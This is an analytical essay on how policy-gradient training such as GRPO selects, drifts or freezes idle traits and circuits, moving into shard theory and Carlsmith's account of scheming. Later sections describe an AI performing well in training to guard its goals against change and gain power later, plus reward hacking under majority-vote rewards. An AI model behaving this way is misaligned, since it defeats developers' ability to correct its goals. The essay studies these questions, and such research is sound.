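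A simulation in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows the same effect with sampled GRPO updates. The policy chose among three equally correct tokens, starting from three different sets of probabilities. The more uneven the starting probabilities, the faster and more predictably the policy collapsed onto one token. Even when they were nearly equal, the policy sampled some tokens more often than others by chance, and training amplified the difference. Once a token became too rare for the policy to sample, the collapse was irreversible. The total probability of a correct token stayed high throughout, so a plot of accuracy would not have revealed the collapse.

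### Updates that commit the policy

In on-policy training an early accident can perpetuate itself, since each update changes which outputs the policy will sample next. The simplest setting for studying this is a bandit, a single repeated choice between options ("arms") that each pay a reward. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, examined how the baseline affects the loop. For the natural gradient with one sample per update, the score of the chosen arm changes by

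$$\alpha\,\frac{r(a)-b}{\pi(a)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $b$ the baseline, and the other scores stay the same. If $b$ lies below every reward, choosing an arm always makes that arm more probable, however bad it is. Chung and colleagues call such updates committal. A high baseline has the opposite effect, because most choices then fall short of it and become less probable.

In the simplest case tested, two arms gave rewards of 1 and 0 and the baseline stayed at −1, so even the zero-reward arm had an advantage of +1. Out of 100 runs of 200 steps, 5%, 14% or 22% ended up on the zero-reward arm, with larger step sizes giving higher percentages.

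Chung and colleagues separate this effect from ordinary noise with a three-armed bandit. The arms gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and starting scores of 0, 3 and 5 gave them initial probabilities of 0.6%, 12% and 88%. The researchers calculated the baseline that minimises the variance of the updates, then shifted it down or up by 0.5, which produces exactly the same variance in either direction. With the lower baseline, some of the 15 runs converged permanently on the 0.7 arm, while all 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best arm. The minimum-variance baseline also failed in some runs, because it can fall below 0.7, and every draw of the 0.7 arm then reinforces that arm. Using the policy's average reward as the baseline led to the best arm, though sometimes slowly.

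In one experiment, an agent in a 10 × 10 gridworld of four rooms could reach goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the two nearer rooms and a goal worth 1 in the farthest. With the baseline shifted down by 1, the agent got stuck in behaviour that reached no goal within the time limit. The update rule caused training to entrench this behaviour even though it earned no reward.

Mei and colleagues quantified this idea as the committal rate. Suppose the policy happens to draw the same arm at every step. The probability of drawing any other arm then shrinks, and if it shrinks like $1/t^{\kappa}$ after $t$ steps, the committal rate is $\kappa$. The plain softmax gradient has a rate of 1. The natural gradient without a baseline makes that probability shrink exponentially, so its rate is infinite.

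A rate of 1 is the borderline. If the chance of drawing something else at step $t$ is $1/(t+1)$, the chance of never doing so is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac23\times\tfrac34\times\dots$, which tends to zero. If the chance is $1/(t+1)^2$, the product tends to one half, so half of all such runs would never try anything else again. Mei and colleagues prove that a rate of at most 1 on every inferior arm is necessary for a method to find the best one with certainty. They also prove that without a baseline, the natural gradient can end up on any arm with positive probability. Their analysis assumes that rewards are noiseless.

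A baseline equal to the policy's average reward brings the natural gradient's rate down to 1 by shrinking the steps near certainty. A policy that nearly always picks one arm has an average reward close to that arm's reward, so drawing the arm again gives almost no advantage and barely moves its score. The policy therefore keeps trying other arms and can switch if it finds a better one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that the usual explanation, reduced variance, cannot be right, because the variance is unbounded with or without the baseline. In one simulation with 20 arms and very noisy rewards, a policy that began with 88% on an arm worth 0.95 took about eight million updates to switch to the best arm, worth 0.97.

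GRPO's group average estimates this baseline, which puts GRPO nearer the cautious end, although the proofs use the exact average rather than one computed from a handful of rollouts. The guarantees also concern only the best reward, so they don't protect either of two habits that earn the same reward. With a baseline at the average, the split between two such habits stops changing once no worse option is left, whatever the split is by then. If the baseline is below both rewards, the policy keeps reinforcing whichever habit it samples and can lock in one by luck.

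### When selection outruns drift

A trait with a small effect on reward is subject to selection and drift together, and over a short run drift can easily be the larger. To compare them, take again the case in which one parameter $\theta$ sets the trait's frequency $p$. Let each update average $B$ rollouts, with advantages $A_i$, and let $s_i$ be 1 if rollout $i$ shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The plain policy-gradient update is

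$$\Delta\theta=\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}A_i\,(s_i-p)$$

If the trait changes the average reward by $D$, the average update has size $\eta D\,p(1-p)$. The random part has a standard deviation of about $\eta\sqrt{v\,p(1-p)/B}$, where $v$ is the variance of the advantage. Over $T$ updates the average part grows in proportion to $T$, and the random part only in proportion to $\sqrt T$, since random steps partly cancel. Selection therefore exceeds one standard deviation of drift when

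$$T>\frac{v}{B\,D^2\,p(1-p)}$$

The learning rate cancels out. With rewards of 0 or 1 and half of the answers right, $v$ is 0.25. For 512 rollouts per update and a trait in 10% of them, the effect of a reward gap of 0.02 takes about 14 updates to reach one standard deviation, and that of a gap of 0.001 takes about 5,400. Exceeding two standard deviations takes four times as long, or roughly 54 and 22,000 updates.

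A circuit that spoils one answer in a thousand would produce the smaller gap. After 1,000 updates, such a trait would have become more common in about one run in three, even though it lowers reward. If it appeared in 1% of rollouts instead of 10%, the threshold would be about 49,000 updates. So for many idle circuits, whether a tiny effect on reward is positive or negative may be a poor guide to what happens in any one run.

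Drift can outweigh selection without being large in absolute terms. At a learning rate of 0.1, ten thousand updates of drift alone would typically move the trait from 10% to about 9.4% or 10.6%. Selection with a gap of 0.001 would move it by a similar amount. In this simple model, a nearly neutral trait will most likely stay close to where it started.

The formula assumes that rollouts are independent and that $p$, $D$ and $v$ stay nearly constant. Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. If mentions of cheddar go with right answers on some prompts and wrong answers on others, the choice of prompts adds noise. With 512 rollouts in groups of eight, the effective number of observations may then be closer to the 64 prompts than to the 512 rollouts, which would raise the threshold.

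Adam rescales each weight's update, which affects selection and drift together. For a trait that depends on a single weight, the threshold, measured in updates, therefore stays roughly the same, but the amount of drift changes. A weight with a weak, noisy gradient hardly moves under the plain rule. Under Adam, it takes steps about as large as any other weight's, mostly in random directions. Larger batches no longer shrink those steps, because Adam scales the less noisy gradient back up, but they do make more of the steps point the way selection favours. When a trait depends on many weights, changes in two weights that would have cancelled under the plain rule may not cancel after Adam has scaled them differently, so a trait that was neutral on average can end up being pushed in one direction.

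### Why convergence freezes traits

GRPO gets no learning signal from a group whose rollouts all earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) presents this as a problem because it stalls learning. When advantages are divided by the spread of rewards, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and implementations such as that of Soubki and colleagues set the advantages to zero.

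Such groups become the norm as a policy improves. At a success rate of 50%, fewer than one group of eight in a hundred is unanimous. At 99%, all eight answers are right in $0.99^8$, or about 92%, of groups, so only about five groups in an update of 64 provide a learning signal. At 99.9%, about one group every two updates does. The true share of unanimous groups is probably higher, because failures tend to cluster on hard prompts. If the model always solves 98% of the prompts and solves the rest half the time, its success rate is still 99%, but about 98% of groups provide no learning signal.

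Convergence therefore stops both selection and drift. A habit that selection was slowly removing stays at whatever level it had reached, and a habit that became common by accident stays common. The policy gradient doesn't maintain these habits, so they can change if something else begins to act on them.

The freeze sets in gradually, and selection weakens faster than drift. Suppose rollouts with a certain habit fail 4% more often, in relative terms, than rollouts without it. When half of the answers are wrong, the reward gap is 0.02, and selection overtakes drift after about 14 updates, as before. When only 1% are wrong, the gap is 0.0004. The reward variance also falls, but not enough to compensate, so selection needs about 1,300 updates to overtake drift.

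Dividing by the spread of rewards partly counteracts the freeze and adds to the drift. In a group with seven right answers and one wrong, the wrong one has an advantage of −0.875 before division and about −2.6 after it, so the update pushes strongly against whatever habits that answer happened to contain. Adam likewise enlarges the small gradients of a nearly converged run. The policy-gradient update vanishes only when rewards tie in every group, and even then momentum from earlier updates continues briefly.

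### Forces that act without differences in accuracy

A KL penalty pulls a neutral trait towards its frequency in the reference policy. In the one-parameter case, the pull on $\theta$ is

$$-\eta\beta\,p(1-p)\,(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. It acts like a spring, and it opposes drift as well as the advantage of common answers. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a strength of 0.01, a trait near 10% would cover about two-thirds of the distance back to its reference level in 11,000 updates. With the same reward noise as before, drift would settle within about half a percentage point of that level instead of spreading further and further.

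The pull toward the reference policy protects habits the policy already had when the developers fixed the reference, and puts steady pressure against habits acquired later. If the developers periodically replace the reference with the current policy, the target of that pull moves too, and slow drift can accumulate.

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping its choices spread out. Chung and colleagues discuss it as a way to stop a policy from settling too early on a bad option, though it also keeps the policy from fully settling on the best one. For a single yes-or-no trait, the bonus acts exactly like a KL penalty whose reference is 50%, so it pulls the trait's frequency towards 50% whether the trait starts out rare or common. With more options, it pulls towards equal probabilities, which weakens any strong preference among equally good options. For example, if the model could equally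 well mention any of a hundred foods at some point, the bonus would pull the probability of cheddar towards 1%.

Length penalties, by contrast, create differences in reward between equally accurate answers of different lengths. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* shows that a reward combining accuracy with a diversity score can still vary within a group when accuracy doesn't. The same algebra applies to length. Suppose four answers are correct, two with 100 tokens and two with 120, and the longer two contain a remark about cheddar. Accuracy alone gives all four an advantage of zero. Adding a per-token penalty gives the short answers a positive advantage and the long ones a negative advantage, so training selects against the remark.

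Even a tiny length penalty is enough to affect training if the implementation divides by the spread of rewards. In the example, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the penalty is 0.1 or 0.0001 per token, because its size scales both the difference in rewards and their spread. A slight penalty is negligible while accuracy still varies within a group, but once all the answers are right, it supplies the whole signal at full strength. Habits that add tokens are then no longer neutral and become less common, while habits that accompany shorter answers spread. If a model never mentions cheese in its arithmetic, its preference for cheese adds no tokens there, so a length penalty could affect that preference only through shared weights.

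Weight decay can weaken even that preference. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update, regardless of the prompts and rewards. When decay weakens a circuit that the task needs, errors return, rewards differ again and the gradient rebuilds the circuit. Nothing rebuilds an idle circuit, although how much of it a run removes depends on the learning rate, the decay setting and the number of updates. As the idle circuit weakens, the behaviour moves towards what the rest of the network would produce alone. The model chooses cheddar less often if the circuit favoured it, and a habit returns if the circuit was suppressing it.

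### When the policy supplies its own reward

All of this assumes that a checker outside the policy decides which answers are right. Some methods instead sample several answers to a problem from the policy and reward those that agree with the majority. The policy's existing preference can then determine which answers are rewarded, and the reward strengthens that preference.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, begins with one problem that has two possible answers, plus and minus. Let $p$ be the probability of plus. If the policy samples three answers per update, the average change in the log-odds of plus is proportional to

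$$F=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is the plain-gradient rule for a trait with reward gap $D$, except that the gap is $2p-1$, the policy's own lead for plus over minus. The push is zero at $p = 50\%$, 0.048 at 60%, 0.096 at 80% and about 0.01 at 99%. An arbitrary initial preference therefore grows until the answers are nearly unanimous, then almost stops changing. GRPO gives the same formula multiplied by $\sqrt2$.

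For a single problem, this only makes the policy more likely to give the answer it already gave most often. Ding and colleagues had found that training on majority votes was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently led to reward hacking (high reward without the intended performance) with 512 or more, and Ding wanted to explain why. In the extreme case, the policy gives the same answer to every problem.

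Ding's explanation depends on shared weights. In the model, each problem's log-odds are the sum of a part specific to that problem and a part common to all problems. The common part represents anything that shifts all the answers in the same direction, such as a format, a bias towards short answers or a tendency to give a particular number. A correct reward would not depend on these traits.

Suppose half of the problems lean towards plus at 60% and the other half towards minus at 60%, so their pushes on the common part are equal and opposite. If sampling noise then shifts every problem slightly towards plus, making the probabilities of plus 65% and 45%, the push towards plus in the first half grows from 0.048 to 0.068, while the push towards minus in the second half shrinks from 0.048 to 0.025. The pushes no longer cancel, and the shift grows. For problems that already lean 95% either way,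 the same calculation gives a net push back towards balance. With three samples per problem, the net push changes from increasing the shift to reducing it at a lean of about 79%.

The outcome depends on a race. As each problem becomes more confident in its own answer, it leaves the range in which nudges grow. With $N$ problems, each specific part receives only $1/N$ of the training, so problems take longer to make up their minds as $N$ increases. The common part receives a contribution from every problem, and it grows at a rate that doesn't depend on $N$. Adding problems therefore gives the shared bias more time. Ding estimates the critical number of problems as

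$$N_c\simeq\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big(F^\star/F(a)\big)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the coupling through the common part, $\delta$ is the size of the initial nudge, $a$ is the initial confidence, and $F^\star$ is the largest value $F$ reaches.

Simulations of this model agree with the estimate. With a coupling of 0.1 and an initial confidence of 62%, the transition came at about 536 problems. In runs that collapsed, the policy's self-assigned reward rose to 0.999 as its accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance. Raising the coupling from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the critical number of problems from 5,750 to 60. Batch size had much less effect. With Adam, the critical number depended on coupling in the same way but was about nine times as large. When every problem started above the 79% line, no answers changed in any of 18 configurations, even with much longer training.

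Ding then trained small Transformers to judge whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three, again with majority votes as the reward. The standard version collapsed more often as the number of problems grew. After 90 steps of supervised training, one such network collapsed in none of six runs with 16 problems and in all six with 512. A modified version answered with the difference between its outputs for the two orders of the digit groups, which cancels any bias common to all inputs. It never collapsed in 168 runs. When Ding added a strong common bias back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good causal evidence that the collapse requires a direction shared between problems.

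The theory was less successful at forecasting. Its main predictor, which used measurements of the network before it was trained on votes, agreed with the majority outcome in 71% of the combinations of network and problem count. Always predicting collapse would have agreed in 73%. The predictor ranked the risky runs above the safe ones but underestimated how often runs collapsed. One network that should have been almost perfectly stable collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. This is partly because the couplings change as the network learns. In one case, a protective coupling, through which growing confidence on one problem raises confidence on others, fell to about a sixth of its strength within one pass through the data. Ding did not test any pretrained language model.

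An attempted remedy shows that even a small network has many shared directions. Ding added a bonus for keeping the pooled answers evenly divided between plus and minus. A strong enough bonus prevented uniform answers in all 24 runs, but accuracy still fell to chance. The bonus suppressed one shared direction, and the next strongest grew in its place, so the network settled on another rule that was balanced but unrelated to the sums.

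An external checker breaks this loop for the answers themselves, because agreement on a wrong answer earns no reward, but it doesn't correct choices it doesn't score. Ding cites an analysis by Fan and colleagues in which, even with correct labels, small batches biased learning towards the solutions the policy happened to sample, and the resulting collapse spread between prompts with related content.

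## Arguments that a policy keeps its circuits alive by choosing its experience

A policy that trains on its own rollouts learns only from the situations it gets into. When the policy acts in an environment, its circuits help determine those situations, along with chance and the update rule. If a circuit makes a household robot avoid the cellar, the training program never scores the robot's behaviour in the cellar. Some writers on AI alignment have concluded that a disposition acquired early can in this way prevent later training from changing it.

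### Reward as reinforcement

The argument starts with *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), which objects to treating reward as a description of what a trained agent will pursue. In Turner's example, a person presses a reward button whenever an AI puts trash in a can. The resulting updates strengthen computations that recognise trash, reach for it and drop it in the can. Suppose the AI later learns that the button produces reward. Turner doesn't expect it to press the button, because past updates strengthened computations about trash and none about buttons, and pressing the button wouldn't put any trash in the can.

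Turner argues that convergence theorems, which seem to contradict this, assume conditions that a real agent doesn't meet. Value iteration, which spreads each reward backwards to all the situations that could lead to it, would send an agent across the world for cocaine if the reward were large enough. But a real agent that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself, and one that never tries cocaine gets no update from it. Turner accepts that an AI that hit the button by accident early on would become more likely to hit it again, and he recommends keeping the button out of reach until the AI can predict what the button does.

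Turner has since narrowed the post twice. He originally claimed that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as "not true in general", writing instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. That agrees with the earlier result that a choice with no effect on expected reward gets no update on average. In September 2023 he limited the post to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, without planning through a model of the environment. An algorithm that plans ahead can find high reward in states it has never visited.

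### The diamond story

Later in 2022, Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* applied this idea to a fictional training run. The AI first learns from prediction and from imitating humans. It then gets reward for approaching diamonds and a penalty for approaching sapphires, other shiny objects or chairs. Turner thinks this would probably produce a circuit that makes the AI more likely to approach whenever its network represents a diamond nearby. The tasks then become harder, from easy chess to real mazes, with a diamond at the end of each.

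Turner calls such a circuit a shard, which in shard theory means something that influences decisions in certain contexts. The early diamond shard leads the agent to diamonds, and the reward it gets there strengthens the shard, which then leads it to more diamonds. Turner writes that this gives the network's concept of a diamond "job security". More exotic concepts could in principle have guided the same actions, but the agent already gets the reward using the existing one, so there is little gradient toward the others. Once the agent can predict how training will change it, it also rejects plans that would weaken the diamond shard, because those plans lead to fewer diamonds.

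Most of the diamond shard's protection comes from the designers, who put a diamond at the end of every task. The shard would be strongly linked with reward even if the agent had no say in where it went. In the story, weaker links appear to offer less protection. A shard for human approval also forms, but it stays weak because approval causes few of the rewards. Occasional mistaken rewards reinforce unrelated habits, such as turning around near a wall, and Turner is content to leave these in place as long as the diamond shard is much stronger. He presents the story as a plausible template with invented details, and lists whether the shard picture is broadly right as an open question.

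The first commenter on the post doubted the role it gives to path dependence, the influence of a network's early learning on its later learning. The commenter suspected that this influence shrinks as networks grow, because each update changes a larger network relatively less, so the order of updates matters less. Larger networks usually also get more data, which might offset this. The commenter also saw no clear reason why a gradient step should elaborate the shard that succeeded rather than strengthen every input that would have helped. One possible reason was that successful subnetworks take over parts of unsuccessful ones early in training, then grow faster because they are larger.

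The reply was that on-policy training doesn't search intelligently for the highest-reward behaviour, and that what it reinforces depends on what the policy explores. That is correct, but it addresses only half of the objection. Exploration determines which situations produce updates, but not how an update divides credit among several circuits active in the same situation.

### When a new task arrives

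One reader asked how the agent would stay motivated by diamonds while it was learning to solve mazes, and put the question as a formula. For an observation $o$, the policy's action probabilities are

$$\pi(\cdot\mid o)=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_i a_i(o)\,f_i(o)\Big)$$

where $f_i(o)$ is the list of scores that shard $i$ gives to the possible actions (its "bids") and $a_i(o)$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the observation activates the shard. Call the diamond shard number 0. When mazes arrive, its bids $f_0$ could change until they solve mazes as well. Alternatively, its activation $a_0$ could fall in mazes while another shard learns to solve them. The reader thought the second outcome might be easier to learn, since it may be hard to attach more and more behaviour to one complicated circuit. If it happened often enough, the diamond shard would lose all its influence.

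Turner did not find this mechanism plausible, but he agreed that the shard could lose influence in some way and called the question quantitative. He argued that an agent that cares about games as well as diamonds still makes diamonds, and that people who take up a new activity don't usually lose their other important values. The analogy with people offers limited support, because mazes might fill most of a training run, while a hobby fills only a small part of a life.

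The formula makes it possible to calculate what plain policy-gradient training does to the activation strength. A small increase in $a_i$ changes the log-probability of an action by the shard's bid for that action minus its average bid under the policy. Weighting this by the advantage and averaging over actions gives

$$\frac{da_i}{dt}=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,f_i)$$

where the covariance runs over the actions the policy takes in that situation. This has the same form as the selection term for a trait, so activation grows if the shard bids higher for actions that earn more.

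Suppose a policy trains in mazes made of two-way forks, where the right path earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. At full activation, the diamond shard adds 2 points to the path that points straight at the diamond, which is the right path at 60% of forks. If no other shard is active, the average push on the diamond shard's activation is +0.042 (before multiplying by the learning rate), so training strengthens it. Now suppose a maze shard learns to add 3 points to the right path at every fork. Where the two shards agree, the policy is already right nearly every time, so the diamond shard adds almost no reward, but where they disagree, it causes mistakes. The push on the diamond shard turns negative once the maze shard adds about a quarter of a point, and it reaches −0.149 when the maze shard adds 3. The diamond shard's activation in mazes then falls until it settles at about 0.11.

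So an old circuit can fade in a new task even though its bids were useful before a better circuit appeared, and this can happen even if complicated circuits aren't hard to extend. How far the fading spreads depends on whether the network can lower the circuit's activation in mazes without lowering it elsewhere. Fading also gives the circuit's bids some protection from further change, because updates to a shard's bids scale with its activation. At an activation of 0.11, the bids change about nine times more slowly than at full activation for the same errors. By then the circuit has lost most of its influence in mazes, but much of its content may remain.

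The same reader also disagreed with Turner about why the concept of a diamond would persist. Turner credited reward, while the reader thought the network would keep the concept because it helps predict the world. Both explanations could be true in Turner's story, where training on prediction continues alongside training on reward, but an arithmetic run that uses only reward has no prediction training to preserve concepts. Even where prediction training does preserve the concept, it needn't preserve the concept's link to action.

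### Machinery the final policy doesn't need

The opposite view is that enough training on reward removes whatever isn't needed to get reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, cites the pseudonymous writer gwern as having argued with Turner that many reinforcement-learning algorithms do optimise for reward. One of the arguments it links to is about the board game Othello.

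*Actually Othello GPT has a linear emergent world* describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move in random legal games of Othello. They never showed it the board, yet it learned to compute the state of the board at every move. A network trained directly to play well seems to represent the board much less accurately. Gwern thinks this is to be expected, because a fully optimised player needs only the facts that affect its choice of move. If Othello had a "win" button on the first turn, the best player would press it and need to know nothing else about the game. Similarly, a table of perfect moves for chess endgames contains no concepts of chess, even if its makers needed them to compute it.

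The Othello comparison is weak evidence that training deletes circuits. The network that played well hadn't first learned to predict random legal games, so it may never have had a good representation of the board to lose. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* found the board layout in seven language models, but those models also learned by predicting moves. To test deletion, researchers would have to start with a network that already represents the board, train it only to win, and check whether the representation survives.

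Turner objected that many different settings of the weights can implement the same optimal policy, some with a model of the board and others with rules of thumb. A proof that training reaches the optimal policy therefore doesn't establish which setting it reaches. He also pointed out that developers stop training language models well before convergence, because continuing would waste computing power. For large models, gwern largely agreed. As an example, gwern doubted that a GPT-5 put in a robot would ever be trained enough to discard most of what it had learned about the world, because such a large model has spare capacity and its earlier training favours retaining abilities it isn't using.

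gwern did still expect losses in a smaller, faster model distilled from the large one, that is, trained to reproduce its behaviour. But distillation builds a new network, and a circuit that the copied behaviour never reveals might simply not form there. For further training of the same large network, the two positions are closer than they first appear. Both allow an unneeded circuit to last through a realistic run.

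### Two rooms

A policy can weaken selection against a habit by avoiding the situations where the habit lowers reward. Suppose a habit lowers reward by 0.1 in room A and has no effect on reward in room B, and the policy shows it equally often in both. If the policy enters A in only 5% of its rollouts, it loses 0.005 reward on average, so selection against the habit is twenty times weaker than if the policy were always in A. The number of updates needed for selection to overtake drift scales with the inverse square of the reward gap, so it is 400 times larger if reward is equally noisy in both rooms.

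Training also acts on the choice of room, however. Let $q$ be the probability of entering A and $p$ the frequency of the habit, and let A pay $E$ more than B to a policy without the habit. With the habit, A pays only $E-0.1$ more. Under the natural gradient, the log-odds of the two choices change at the rates

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q}=\eta\,(E-0.1\,p),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p}=-0.1\,\eta\,q$$

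With a learning rate of 0.1 and a habit that starts at 90%, these equations give:

| Entry into A | Extra pay in A ($E$) | Outcome for the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Always | any | Falls to 10% in about 440 updates |
| Fixed at 5% | any | Falls to 10% in about 8,800 updates |
| Starts at 5%, then changes with training | 0.3 | Falls to 10% in about 580 updates |
| Starts at 5%, then changes with training | 0.06 | Stays at about 88% |
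| Starts at 30%, then changes with training | 0.06 | Eventually disappears |

In the third row, A gives more reward than B even with the habit, so training makes the policy enter A more often, and the habit loses most of its protection within a few hundred updates. In the fourth row, A gives less reward than B as long as the habit is common, so the policy learns to avoid A before selection has much effect on the habit. A policy that both dropped the habit and moved to A would get 0.06 more reward, but entering A with the habit lowers reward, and dropping the habit gains almost nothing for a policy that is rarely in A. With these numbers, the habit persists if the policy initially enters A less than about 27% of the time.

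When a circuit causes the avoidance, any reward lost by avoiding A counts against that circuit. Suppose a circuit produces both the habit and a reluctance to enter A, so that the policy enters A 5% of the time with the circuit and 50% of the time without it. When $E$ is 0.3, the circuit lowers average reward by 0.14, compared with 0.05 if it produced only the habit, so the avoidance nearly triples the selection against it. When $E$ is 0.06, the avoidance helps the circuit by shrinking the reduction in average reward from 0.05 to 0.032. In this example, avoidance protects the circuit only if a policy with the habit earns less reward in A than in B.

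The policy also has to control what it encounters. In an arithmetic run, the training program supplies the questions, and the policy chooses only how to work on them. An agent that browses websites or explores a codebase has more control over what it encounters, but deliberate exploration can still keep it from avoiding A completely. For example, if an entropy bonus kept the agent entering A 5% of the time, the habit would erode on the 8,800-update schedule.

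Avoidance removes one source of pressure on a circuit but does not reinforce the circuit, which weight decay or updates through shared weights can still erode. Training strengthens the circuit, as it does in the diamond story, only if the circuit is correlated with higher reward in the situations the policy does enter.

#### A jumping game

A LessWrong contributor proposed an experiment in which avoidance would compete with reward. The idea came from an example of a person who studies mathematics every evening and one day takes ketamine beforehand. The evening is enjoyable, which reinforces taking the drug, but the studying goes terribly. The next evening, the person knows how ketamine affects their studying and doesn't take it because of their long-standing commitment to study, without needing any elaborate reflection about changing values.

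The proposed game rewards an agent for jumping high. After some training, the researchers add green potions that weaken its jumps but multiply its reward enough that drinking them increases total reward. The contributor tentatively predicted that the agent would try green potions and then avoid them, because it would already have a strong tendency to avoid whatever weakens its jumps. Red potions would strengthen its jumps but lower total reward, and the contributor expected training to eventually remove the agent's tendency to drink them.

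The proposal reported no results. A green potion resembles a room that gives more reward, and the calculation for such a room suggests that any avoidance would be temporary. Each potion the agent still drinks makes it more likely to drink the next, so the avoidance lasts only if it becomes nearly complete before reward reinforces drinking enough to reverse it. The agent also needs a component that predicts how the potion will affect its jumps and influences its choice, which plain policy-gradient training on reward doesn't guarantee. The contributor recognised that reinforcement and the learned association might be in a race, and a reply suggested that predictions can win it by changing behaviour before the slower credit assignment takes effect. To find out whether the avoidance is stable, researchers would have to keep training long after the agent first refuses a potion.

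### Performing well in order to stay the same

An agent that understood its own training might protect a goal deliberately. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalises Omohundro's argument that intelligent agents tend to preserve their goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions pursue it too. The paper considers agents that can rewrite themselves, and concludes that this ability is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of rewriting itself and evaluates the future by its current goal. An agent that evaluated the future by whatever goal it would have after the rewrite could replace a hard goal with an easy one and count the change as an improvement.

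A policy in training usually can't choose its own updates, but it produces the behaviour from which the training program computes them. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether an AI might perform well in training to gain power later, which Carlsmith calls scheming. In the best-known version of the idea, the AI performs well to stop training from changing its goals. For example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips would do whatever training rewards until it had a chance to make them. In the two-room example, this corresponds to entering A and dropping the habit there. The habit then doesn't reduce reward, so training doesn't select against it.

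This goal-guarding makes sense only if three conditions hold. The goal must concern what happens after the current training episode, so that future agents with the same goal would help achieve it. Performing well must preserve the goal better than performing poorly would. Agents with the preserved goal must also have a good enough chance of gaining power later to justify the wait. Carlsmith finds the first condition plausible and the other two much less certain.

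Some analysts expect an AI's goals to stop changing once it aims for high reward. They argue that it already uses its abilities to pursue the best available target, so further training would improve only those abilities. Carlsmith calls this the crystallisation hypothesis and doubts it because it assumes that a network's goals are separate from its abilities. If the same tastes, impulses and patterns of attention serve as both, an update that improves performance may also change the goals.

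Carlsmith illustrates this with an altruist who accepts billions from a trillionaire to stack bricks in a desert for a million years. While the altruist works, a machine adjusts their brain to make any better-than-expected stacking more likely and any worse-than-expected stacking less likely. This is essentially a policy gradient, with the advantage being how much better or worse than expected the stacking goes. The altruist stacks as well as possible to keep the machine from altering anything else. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that the altruist would still come to love good brickwork and feel revulsion at a crooked brick.

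In a GRPO run, any protection from crystallisation would depend on the reward the policy earns, not on its motive for earning it. Updates stop once every rollout earns full reward, whether the policy succeeded out of honest interest or to guard a goal. Until then, they continue regardless of what the policy is trying to protect.

Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with a different objection. If nearly any long-term goal would lead an AI to perform well, training does not favour one such goal over another, and a goal of making paperclips might gradually become a goal of making staples. The content of the goal is then reward-neutral, although having some long-term goal still affects behaviour. Judging by the earlier one-parameter calculation, drift alone might change the content only slowly, but it could change much faster if the goal shares weights with the skills being trained.

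An AI that foresaw this would have less reason to perform well for the sake of paperclips. The staple-making AI that might replace it would face the same problem, so the strategy seems to work either for all such goals or for none. Carlsmith doesn't work through this circularity in detail, but he guesses that an AI that expected its goal to change in this way wouldn't try to protect it.

Protecting a goal from training also takes effort. The model has to think about the training process, work out that performing well serves its goal, and check whether the time has come to act differently. A model that simply likes the task can skip this reasoning. If skipping it raises reward, training can favour that model, and developers could increase the pressure by giving models less time to reason.

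A looser version of goal-guarding requires only that enough of the original goals remain. A paperclip maker might become a maker of blue paperclips, which wastes resources on paint but still leaves the world with plenty of paperclips. The outcome then depends on how much the goals change. Carlsmith imagines an animal-rights activist who is attached to a similar brain-adjusting machine while working on a factory farm for decades to earn money for the cause. The activist might grow hardened to the animals nearby and still donate the money, whereas an altruist who came out of the desert caring only about bricks would no longer donate.

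Carlsmith expects a model's goals to change more when training allows little shortfall from the maximum reward, because goals that keep changing may then do so until they reach whatever form earns the most reward. If training allows a larger shortfall, the changes might stay small. He estimates about a 25% chance that standard methods for training a capable, goal-directed model that understands its situation would produce one that performs well in substantial part to gain power later. That estimate includes routes to scheming other than goal-guarding.

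Even an AI that expected training to change it a lot might choose to perform well if refusing would lead to larger changes. Similarly, the altruist in the desert might keep stacking because a failed escape would bring harsher adjustments. But choosing the smaller change doesn't guarantee that the original goal survives. If the trillionaire wanted someone who would spend the prize money on bricks, the machine may well turn the altruist into that person, even though the altruist started stacking for a different reason.

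## Measurements of weights and circuits during training

Carlsmith's altruist comes to love bricks because the machine changes more of the altruist's brain than bricklaying requires. Researchers can measure how widely reinforcement learning changes a language model by comparing its weights before and after training.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights of public models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights did not change. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after about 8,000 updates. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The paper covers seven training methods, including some that learn from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO).

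Mukherjee and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown of weight changes, using 21 saved copies of a 7-billion-parameter model from one training run with PRIME. PRIME is a policy-gradient method that scores the intermediate steps of a solution as well as the final answer. About 20% of the weights ended the run with new values. Another 8% changed during the run but returned to their starting values. The remaining 72% appeared never to change, although this group would also include any weight that changed and returned between two saves.

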